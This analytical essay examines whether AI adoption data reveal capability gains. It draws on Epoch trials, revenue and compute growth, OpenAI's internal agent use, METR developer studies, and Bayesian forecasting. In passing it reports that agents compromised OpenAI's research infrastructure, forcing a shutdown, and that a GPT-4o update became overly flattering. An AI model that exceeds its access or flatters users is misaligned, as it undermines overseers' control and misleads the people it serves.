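Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work, which brings in more of this context. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how researcher Anson Ho tried to automate parts of his job early in 2026 and found that the models failed every task. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser that can act for its user, moved part of an article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack but handled the footnotes badly. Claude Opus 4.5 analyzed some data and wrote an article that looked acceptable at first, but it had so many problems of style and accuracy that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch. He gave AI a 5 percent chance of being able to do this writing task by the end of 2026, and a 50 percent chance by around late 2028 or early 2029.

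*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a larger trial from October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to human work. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. The models handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed at the more open-ended parts. Even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee when Hong tested them in November.

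These results favor Patel. Epoch's staff wanted to find out what the models could do, gave them access to the work and didn't have to persuade anyone to use them, so when a model still couldn't produce what the group needed, the cause was the model's limited ability. But eleven tasks from one research group are a small sample, and people may judge work harshly when it could replace their own.

A score of 65 percent also doesn't mean an employer gets 65 percent of the value. If fixing a draft article takes longer than writing a new one, the draft is worth nothing, whatever its score. As with coding agents, scores could therefore rise for a long time with little effect on use, until a small further gain made many tasks worth handing over to the model. This would look like slow adoption of a capable technology, even though each decision not to use the model was sensible.

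Hong and colleagues give several reasons why AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. Benchmark developers often design tests to show progress over earlier models rather than to compare models with people, and they often include only tasks that are easy to grade. AI companies also sometimes train models for a particular benchmark, much as schools teach students to pass the SAT. Slow adoption can therefore be a useful sign that benchmark scores overstate what AI can do, even when it is a poor measure of AI capability.

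Other tests support Patel's more specific claim about learning. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, a benchmark that uses a complex board game to test whether models improve with experience, and concluded that they struggle to. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter also published *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which draws on two case studies. So even the leading advocates of the diffusion explanation don't think diffusion is the only thing missing.

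Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, judges Fable 5.2 more favorably. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls it "almost" AGI, which he defines for this purpose as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. This is compatible with Epoch's results, because a model can be expert at most tasks and still fail at a few that a particular job requires. Mollick adds that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. A model could therefore fully meet his definition and still be unable to do the other work people are paid for.

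None of these trials tests Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about barriers, because the trials leave out the institutions that are supposed to cause the delay. A better test would measure how long firms take to hand over work in which agents already meet professional standards. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such cases would challenge their view much more strongly. They are expanding their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, to detect when agents cross the capability thresholds needed for large effects in various fields.

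Programming is the closest case so far. Many individual programmers reported switching to coding agents within months of the November 2025 models. Amodei says large companies are adopting them more slowly than individuals, but much faster than they usually adopt new technology. This pattern fits his account better than Patel's or Narayanan and Kapoor's. But programmers can check their code by running it, and they don't need a license, so delays in medicine and law could be much longer.

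## Can wider use make AI improve faster?

Users and revenue are poor measures of how fast AI is improving, but they can make it improve faster later. Revenue and the investment it attracts pay for computing power for the next models. Companies can also learn from how people use their products, and AI researchers can use AI in their own work.

### Revenue and compute

ChatGPT's launch is an example of use leading to later progress. The rush of users in late 2022 showed little about how fast AI was improving then, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) credits those users, and the billions in revenue that followed, with setting off an investment boom. Nvidia's sales of AI chips more than quadrupled in 2023. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, revenue buys more *compute* (the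 computing power used to train and run models), and more compute produces better AI.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on compute and infrastructure is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and about threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Revenue doesn't have to cover all of this. Dario Amodei gave Patel a simplified example of a model that costs $1 billion to train, brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run. The model makes a $2 billion profit, but the company is already spending $10 billion to train the next one. Investors supply the other $8 billion, presumably more willingly when customers are paying for the current model. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarizes an August 2026 case study of Anthropic by Campbell Hutcheson, who concluded that financing is unlikely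 to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. If chips and data centers are scarcer than money, an extra billion dollars of revenue may do little to speed up the next model.

Money also takes time to turn into a better model. A data center takes a year or two to build, and newly sold chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Only about 16 million would have been running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. AI companies then have to train and test their models, so much of the revenue from 2026 will probably affect models released in 2027 or later.

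A company that needs compute quickly can rent a data center that already exists. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which belongs to its competitor xAI and holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. The deal could speed up Anthropic's progress without adding to the world's compute.

In the meantime, users and researchers compete for the same chips. Amodei gives the example of a company that buys its compute in advance and plans to use half for customers and half for research. If demand is higher than expected, the company makes more profit but has less compute for research. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet full demand, and by May the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30 percent that year. A surge in adoption can therefore slow research at first, even if the extra profit funds more of it later.

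### Why ten times the revenue doesn't buy ten times the progress

Suppose a model's test score *S* rises with the logarithm of the compute *C* behind it:

*S* = *a* + *k* log *C*

where *a* and *k* are constants. Amodei says that companies have published results like this for math contests, and that Anthropic sees the same pattern when it trains models by trial and error on a wide variety of tasks. At constant prices, going from $4 billion to $40 billion of compute a year then adds as many points as going from $40 billion to $400 billion.

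If compute normally quadruples every year, a company that suddenly had ten times as much would jump ahead by log 10/log 4, or about 1.7 years of normal progress. The gain would be smaller if some of the normal progress comes from better training methods. To get the same gain again, the company would need another tenfold increase in compute.

The formula also helps explain why companies don't put nearly all their compute into research. Amodei pointed out that raising research's share from 50 to 70 percent gives researchers only 1.4 times as much compute. That is worth about three months of normal progress. If unexpected demand cut the share from 50 to 30 percent, the company would lose about four months of progress.

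A fixed number of points on a test can still be a large gain in what a model can do. If the logarithm of the time horizon follows the formula, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, which could be more than ten. But the time horizon would keep doubling at a steady pace only if compute also kept multiplying.

Wider use may not be able to make AI improve faster for long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that they have been growing faster than the industry. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20 percent share becomes roughly 80 percent within five years. After that, they can't grow faster than chip production. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centers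 every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

You and Bye also ask whether each new level of capability starts its own adoption curve. If it does, each improvement brings in new revenue to pay for the next. If people adopt frontier AI only once, as they did the refrigerator, revenue growth will slow as the market fills up, and so will the growth in compute that depends on it.

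### Learning from experience

Manufacturers often get better at making a product as they make more of it. In 1936, the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labor needed to build an airplane fell by about the same percentage each time total production doubled. This became known as *Wright's law*:

*c* = *AQ*^(−*w*)

Here *c* is the cost of a unit, *Q* is the number produced so far, *A* is the cost of the first unit and *w* determines how fast the cost falls. If *w* is 0.32, every doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20 percent. If production causes the fall in cost, every sale helps improve the technology.

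The passage of time can produce the same data. If total production grows at a steady rate *r*, then

ln *c* = constant − *wrt*

so cost falls by the same percentage every year. Suppose total production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent. The cost then falls by 10.6 percent a year. A theory that costs fall by 10.6 percent a year regardless of production would fit these figures equally well. The theories disagree only when production changes pace. If a subsidy made total production double every year, Wright's law would predict a 20 percent annual fall in cost, while the other theory would still predict 10.6 percent. Cause can also run the other way, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

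In *How predictable is technological progress?*, J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016) forecast the costs of 53 technologies from past cost trends, without production figures. Their method was good at predicting the size of its own errors. Production may still matter, because when it grows steadily, a time trend includes its effect. Wars provide a better test, since governments order weapons for reasons largely unrelated to falling costs. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Farmer (2022) studied American production during the Second World War and concluded that experience and the passage of time both mattered.

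It is unclear how well Wright's law applies to AI. Workers in an airplane factory learn as they build, but a language model doesn't change when it answers a question. It can use what someone tells it during a conversation, but Amodei acknowledged in February 2026 that Anthropic was still working on models that keep learning on the job. For use to improve a model, the company has to train on data from that use, or its engineers have to learn something themselves. Wright's law is also mostly about cost. Engineers who serve billions of requests have a strong incentive to make each one cheaper, but cheaper requests don't directly make the best model more capable.

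Data from use clearly helped early on. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models largely on requests customers sent to the company's API. People preferred the answers of one of these models, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But customers mainly supplied the questions. OpenAI paid contractors to write good answers and rank the models' attempts, and it could have paid people to write more questions too.

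Later data of the same kind is probably worth less, because a model that already writes polite emails well will improve little from millions more requests for them. Programming data is more useful because the company learns that something went wrong when a programmer rejects an agent's change or the code fails its tests. Someone who reads a false answer about history may close the window without reporting the error. Users' approval can also be misleading. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed.

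Having the most users hasn't been enough to produce the best model. Meta AI has a billion monthly users and ChatGPT has far more users than Claude, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as one of the two models at the top of its capability index in November 2026. The comparison is rough, since the companies also differ in money, staff and the kind of data they get. The many programmers who use Claude may give Anthropic more useful data than a much larger number of people asking everyday questions on WhatsApp would.

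### Agents inside OpenAI

AI can also speed up its own development if researchers use it to write code, run experiments and fix problems. This doesn't require wide adoption, because a company can give a model to its own researchers before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Outside customers may help pay for this internal use, but they also compete with the researchers for chips.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, valued at the prices OpenAI charges developers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Before June, agents in the research organization ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday.

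Epoch AI estimates that this spending recently doubled about every month. It based the estimate on a curve whose growth rate can change at certain dates, called breakpoints. Doubling every month for a year would multiply spending by about 4,000, so growth this fast can't continue for long.

The rise was also uneven. In OpenAI's chart, as Willison (2026) describes it, daily spending by the median researcher was near zero in February, about $50 in April and $150 in June. It stayed near that level for several weeks, into July, then doubled twice in about a month to roughly $600 in August. Willison's best guess is that spending jumped because OpenAI's staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

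Willison's guess is plausible, and it would mean that better AI caused the jump in use, but it would not show whether the extra use then improved AI. Part of the jump could also reflect price, because the same number of tokens counts as more spending if the new model costs more per token. OpenAI also temporarily shut down part of its training system on July 20, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and teams had to rearrange their work, which may have affected their use. Records of when each team got the new model, and how many tokens it used before and after, would help test Willison's guess.

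### Why use is not research output

OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to grow more slowly than these figures. Research has many steps, and as agents speed up some of them, the ones they can't do become the bottlenecks. Compute is another limit. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown a lot. People also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

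Spending and agent hours measure how much researchers use AI, regardless of what they get from it. An agent that works on a bug for eight hours and fails counts as one agent-workday, while an agent that fixes the bug in five minutes counts as about a hundredth of one. Replacing the first agent with the second would improve research but lower the total number of agent-workdays.

The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much of a programmer's work it does. Amodei had predicted that AI would soon write 90 percent of code, and he told Patel that this had come true at Anthropic and some other companies, but he called it "a very weak criterion". Patel compared it to the use of compilers, the programs that turn what a programmer writes into instructions a computer can run. Compilers write all of those instructions, but they don't do all of the programmer's work.

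*Amdahl's law*, which Amodei mentioned, shows how much the rest of the work matters. If a task takes up a share *s* of researchers' time and AI makes it *k* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*]

Suppose writing code takes 30 percent of researchers' time. If AI makes coding ten times faster, they get through their work 1.37 times as fast. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, they would get through it only 1.43 times as fast, because the other 70 percent would take as long as before.

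In February, Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's overall work by perhaps 15 to 20 percent, compared with about 5 percent six months earlier. Removing 13 to 17 percent of the work would produce the same speed-up, even though AI was writing 90 percent of the code. This was an informal guess by someone who sells the models, but it is much lower than the share of code might suggest. Patel asked why the company with the best coding model didn't build a lasting lead if the gains were so large. Amodei replied that the speed-up had only just become large enough to matter, and that competitors were using Anthropic's models too.

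OpenAI also published evidence that is more closely tied to research output than spending is. Agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. Researchers posted fewer questions in a main internal channel for technical help, and one team stopped holding office hours for people whose experiments weren't working. This is better evidence because it suggests that agents solved problems that had been delaying researchers, but it doesn't show how much sooner OpenAI will have a better model.

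### Doing more, and doing what matters

Even a record of finished work can exaggerate the benefit. Epoch AI studied 41 main contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex and asked three AI models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2025, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this estimate on 2 percent of their working days. A year later, they did so on 8 percent. The 2 percent represents only about two of 101 days, but the share was near 1 percent in each of the next two quarters, so the rise in 2026 looks real.

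Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI wouldn't have built all the same things. METR (2026) explains the problem with an example, applied here to a ten-hour day. A programmer writes documents, which take one hour each, and code changes, which take five hours each. The value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of changes. The best plan is five documents and one change. If AI cuts the time for a change to one hour, the best plan becomes five of each.

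| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the old day's work | 10 hours of work now takes 6 | 67 percent |
| Value of the day's work | √25 compared with √5 | 124 percent |
| Time saved on the new day's work | 30 hours of work now takes 10 | 200 percent |

Estimating how long the new day's work would have taken without AI gives 200 percent, well above the true gain in value. The gap can be much larger if people use AI for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which they would never have bothered with before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a minor experiment.

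A METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers found a similar gap. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. These estimates may be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew its research on how badly people judge these gains, reported the smallest gains.

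### METR's developer trials

That research began with a randomized trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The trial recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025.

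AI increased the time the developers needed by 19 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 39 percent. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. Outside experts in economics had predicted a cut of 39 percent, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38 percent.

Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to new projects or unfamiliar code.

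The trial is strong evidence that people can adopt a tool and believe it helps them while it slows them down. Many of the developers kept using Cursor, and some said that working with AI took less effort. That may be a good reason to use it, but it doesn't speed up research. When Patel brought up the trial, Amodei replied that the gains at Anthropic were "really unambiguous" and that the company could see them in its model launches. The launches are real evidence of progress, but we can't tell from them how much of it came from coding tools, and the trial is a good reason not to rely on developers' impressions.

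METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18 percent for the ten developers who had taken part before, with an interval from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated cut was 4 percent, with an interval from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

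The true gain was probably larger, because AI had become so popular that it skewed the results. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One held back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that take ten hours each by hand. AI cuts three of them to two hours each and doesn't help with the rest. If the developer submits only the other seven, the trial finds no effect, although AI has cut the total from 100 hours to 76. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. And some developers ran several agents at once, so it was hard to tell how long each task took.

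METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much faster. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes a little further, saying the data suggest "material acceleration" from newer models. That reading is reasonable if one allows for the missing tasks, but the measured effects alone don't establish it. The trial also started well before the agents that OpenAI's researchers were using in August 2026, so it can't settle how much those agents help.

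Longer time horizons can't settle the question either because, as METR points out, doubling a model's time horizon doesn't double the share of work it automates. Measuring the effect on research would require records of how long people spend instructing agents, waiting for them, and checking and fixing their work.

Even a modest speedup in AI research would be important. If AI made all of AI research 20 percent faster, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would double every three months instead, and would grow 16-fold in a year rather than tenfold. But the 3.6-month doubling time already includes whatever help researchers were getting from AI when METR measured it, so only additional help would shorten it. That help would have to speed up the whole research process, including the experiments that are waiting for chips.

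## How should forecasters use adoption data?

Because capability and adoption can move separately, a good forecaster of one may be bad at forecasting the other. A few surveys and published predictions cover both, so we can compare forecasters' errors on capability with their errors on adoption.

### Track records

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast several measures of AI for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 people took part. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers can.

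The forecasters' median predictions of benchmark scores were mostly good. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they predicted 40 percent and the best model scored 40.7 percent. Their predictions were 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real programming problems, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and it was actually $30.4 billion.

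About half of the revenue error came from old data. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the total had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the survey's figure. The same growth from the correct starting point would have given about $22 billion, which would still have been too low because revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

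They were also too confident about revenue. Some gave a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained the actual revenue figure 58 percent of the time, compared with an average of 81 percent for the five benchmarks. However, everyone was predicting the same revenue figure, so one surprising year could make many of them miss together.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, took the same survey and reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for revenue. The scenario *AI 2027* erred in the same directions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, below the predicted 85 percent. But OpenAI's annualized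 revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

In an older tournament, by contrast, forecasters underestimated AI capability. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, questioned 169 experts and *superforecasters* (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI did reach that level by then. Yet both groups greatly overestimated the deployment of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The machines captured 0.01 million tons in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million tons from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. We can't use carbon capture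 to predict how quickly people will adopt AI, but the errors don't fit a general tendency to underestimate new technology.

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, published a forecast, "What 2026 looks like". Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* that its predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate", but that its predictions about social effects were overall not even right in direction. Kokotajlo conceded this in a podcast. Scott Alexander, who worked with him on *AI 2027*, was more generous in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, calling the forecast a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". People remember the forecast largely because it was so accurate about the technology, so judging by it may lead us to overestimate how much better forecasters usually are at predicting capability than social effects.

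None of these records suggests that people who underestimate capability also tend to underestimate adoption. But most of the results are for groups, and a group's median can hide a link between each person's errors on capability and adoption. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which announced the next round of AI Digest's survey, provides a little evidence about individuals. In the 2025 round, the project's staff did particularly well on Cybench, where scores rose faster than the median forecaster expected, and on public concern about AI, which rose more slowly than the median forecaster expected, so they had not simply expected everything to happen fast. The 2026 round again has separate questions on benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, and its results could provide a better test if AI Digest publishes how each person's errors are related.

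### Changing a forecast after a test

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since June 2025, with separate rounds on AI progress and adoption. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest METR time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year at an 80 percent success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' forecast implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months. That was close to METR's average since 2019, but METR had already reported much faster growth for recent models.

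Cotra reacted more strongly to test results. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecasts for the end of the year were a 24-hour time horizon at 50 percent success and $110 billion in combined revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra then raised the time-horizon forecast to more than 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), partly because agents had also completed some precisely specified projects that would take people weeks or months.

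That revision may have gone too far. In November, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, which is much closer to Cotra's original forecast. The comparison is imperfect because METR had switched to new, harder tasks. But METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, so it was a weak reason to quadruple a forecast.

Cotra was right that progress was faster than expected in some other areas. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored ten predictions about what AI could do by the end of the year, and estimated that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted. AI was well ahead of the predictions in mathematics, with a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad. Its progress in organizing events was roughly on track, and Cotra knew of no wedding that AI had planned from start to finish.

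Revenue again exceeded Cotra's median forecast. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $81 billion, according to a regulatory filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and OpenAI had already passed $40 billion in August. The combined total of more than $120 billion is still well inside the range of $60 billion to $300 billion that Cotra had considered likely.

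### Dating advanced AI from revenue

Some forecasters use revenue to estimate when AI will be able to do most work. If revenue today is *R*₀, it multiplies by *g* each year, and AI that capable would bring in *R*\*, then the time until it arrives is

*T* = ln(*R*\*/*R*₀) / ln *g*

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) applies this method to jobs that people can do from home. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in these jobs. Scaling this to the world economy gives $30 trillion, which Erdil reduced to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer of these jobs. Erdil then projected that if Nvidia's revenue kept growing as it had in the past, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years, around 2032 or 2033.

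Erdil thought this date was probably too early. Since early 2023, Nvidia's annualized revenue had been growing by a steady $20 billion a quarter, and at that pace it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion. Erdil expected something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30 percent each time revenue doubled. There is a precedent in internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s before growth slowed about tenfold after the dot-com boom. Partly for this reason, Erdil's median estimate for automating all remote work was about 20 years.

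The $20 trillion threshold has the same weakness as Patel's argument from revenue, because competition could keep the price of AI far below the wages of the people it replaces. Nvidia's revenue is also an indirect measure of adoption, since it reflects what companies spend on chips, often in the hope of finding customers later.

When forecasters extrapolate AI revenue to a threshold, an error in the threshold matters less than an error in the growth rate. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) considers an extrapolation in which revenue starts at $20 billion and grows 4.1-fold a year, reaching the $100 trillion threshold around the end of 2031. Lowering the threshold to $10 trillion would bring the date forward by only 1.6 years. But if revenue doubled each year, reaching $100 trillion would take 12 years instead of six. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how long rapid growth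 lasts, which forecasters can't learn from past revenue. The AI Futures Project gives this method some weight but prefers to extrapolate capability directly.

AI companies' revenue growth has not slowed as Erdil's argument would suggest. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion a year later and $105 billion in August 2026, according to You and Bye. If it tripled every year from then on, it would match the current world economy in about six years, though they call this calculation very naive. Erdil's forecast was about growth over eight years and used Nvidia's revenue, so a year and a half of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue can't refute it.

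Even extending a very fast trend underestimated Anthropic's revenue. In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's revenue was growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold, and projected that both would reach about $43 billion in August. OpenAI was close to that, but Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. Anthropic had reportedly expected no more than fourfold growth in 2026.

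Anthropic's figures also show how unstable these forecasts can be. Its annualized revenue went from $9 billion to $65 billion in the first seven months of 2026, a rate of about 30-fold a year. It then rose to $81 billion over the next three months, a rate of 2.4-fold a year. At the first rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion in autumn 2028, and at the second it would do so around the end of 2034. Growth was uneven even within those three months. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, reports that the filing showed a one-month surge and included a warning that growth may slow sharply. METR's estimates of capability growth changed far less during the year.

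*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, relates revenue to capability rather than to time. It finds that the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index, which has recently risen by about 15 points a year. If a shortage of data centers slowed the index's growth, the forecast revenue growth would slow too. The update acknowledges that this leaves out other influences on revenue, such as profit margins and the share of a company's computing power used to serve customers.

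Those omissions become a serious problem if someone uses the relationship in reverse to infer capability from revenue. Anthropic's growth in the first seven months of 2026 would imply a gain of 13 points on the index, compared with about 9 at the usual pace. Its growth over the next three months would imply a gain of 1.4 points, compared with almost 4. A forecaster using this method would conclude that progress had sped up and then slowed to less than half its usual pace.

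### Updating on a surge in users

Forecasters can still learn about capability from adoption, but they should first forecast each series separately, starting from its own trend. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that extended current trends, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. A forecast of time horizons should start from METR's data, and a forecast of revenue should start from the latest revenue figures. Forecasters can then adjust the revenue forecast for expected changes in price, access or products without changing the capability forecast.

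If adoption is higher than expected, forecasters should look for causes other than faster AI improvement. The company may have cut its price, opened in a new country, put the product inside an existing app or changed its definition of a user. Forecasters can't distinguish these causes from faster improvement using the adoption curve alone.

The forecaster can then estimate a *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. By Bayes' rule,

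new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Here is an example with invented numbers. A forecaster thinks capability growth is equally likely to have doubled or stayed the same over the past year. Then a chatbot gains far more users than expected. The forecaster gives such a surge a probability of 0.6 if growth has doubled and 0.4 if it hasn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the odds that growth has doubled rise from 1 to 1.5, and the probability rises from 50 to 60 percent.

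Suppose the forecaster sees an unexpectedly good result on a private test instead of the surge. If this result has a probability of 0.8 when growth has doubled and 0.1 when it hasn't, the likelihood ratio is 8 and the probability that growth has doubled rises to 89 percent. The test is much stronger evidence than the surge, mainly because the result would be unlikely if growth hadn't changed.

The surge is weak evidence because it has so many other possible causes. Suppose that price cuts, publicity and the like have a 40 percent chance of causing a surge, regardless of capability. If capability growth has doubled, that has a separate one-in-three chance of causing one. A surge then fails to happen only if neither cause produces it, so its probability when growth has doubled is

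1 − 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.6

If the forecaster checks and finds no change in price, access or publicity, the chance of a surge from other causes is only 5 percent. The probability of a surge is then 0.05 if growth hasn't doubled and 1 − 0.95 × 2/3, or about 0.37, if it has. The likelihood ratio is 7.3, so this surge is almost as informative as the test.

The test can also lose most of its value if the company trained its model on very similar questions, because a high score might then have a probability of 0.5 even without faster growth.

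| Evidence | Probability if growth has doubled | Probability if it hasn't | Likelihood ratio | Chance that growth has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge in users | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 60 percent |
| Surge with other causes mostly ruled out | 0.37 | 0.05 | 7.3 | 88 percent |
| Good result on a private test | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 89 percent |
| Good result on a test the company trained for | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 62 percent |

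In this example, a period without a surge would lower the probability to 40 percent, whether or not the forecaster had ruled out other causes. The lack of a surge is only weak evidence against faster progress because faster progress often wouldn't cause one.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Jumps in users, revenue and tokens may have a single cause, such as a popular new feature that attracts paying customers who use a lot of tokens. In that case, once a forecaster knows about the jump in users, the other two are expected whether or not AI progress is rapid, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1. If the jump in users has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, all three together raise the probability of rapid progress from 50 to about 60 percent. A forecaster who treated them as independent and gave each a ratio of 1.5 would multiply the ratios to get about 3.4 and wrongly arrive at 77 percent.

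If a model scores well on a test and millions of people sign up because they read about the score, the sign-ups add little to what the forecaster already learned from the test.

Agreement between forecasting methods can be misleading for the same reason. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* makes three estimates of when AI will fully automate coding, one from revenue, one from time horizons and one from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo was struck that all three "independently" gave basically the same date, and became somewhat more confident as a result.

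The three methods are less independent than their agreement suggests. Each estimates how much computing power and software progress full automation will require, but they all rely on the same model of how fast those inputs will grow. If that model is too optimistic, all three dates will be too early. Kokotajlo also chose the main assumptions for all three. According to the update, the forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing assumptions, but may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. The agreement is some evidence that Kokotajlo's assumptions are consistent with one another, but much weaker evidence that the date is right.

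### When adoption deserves more weight

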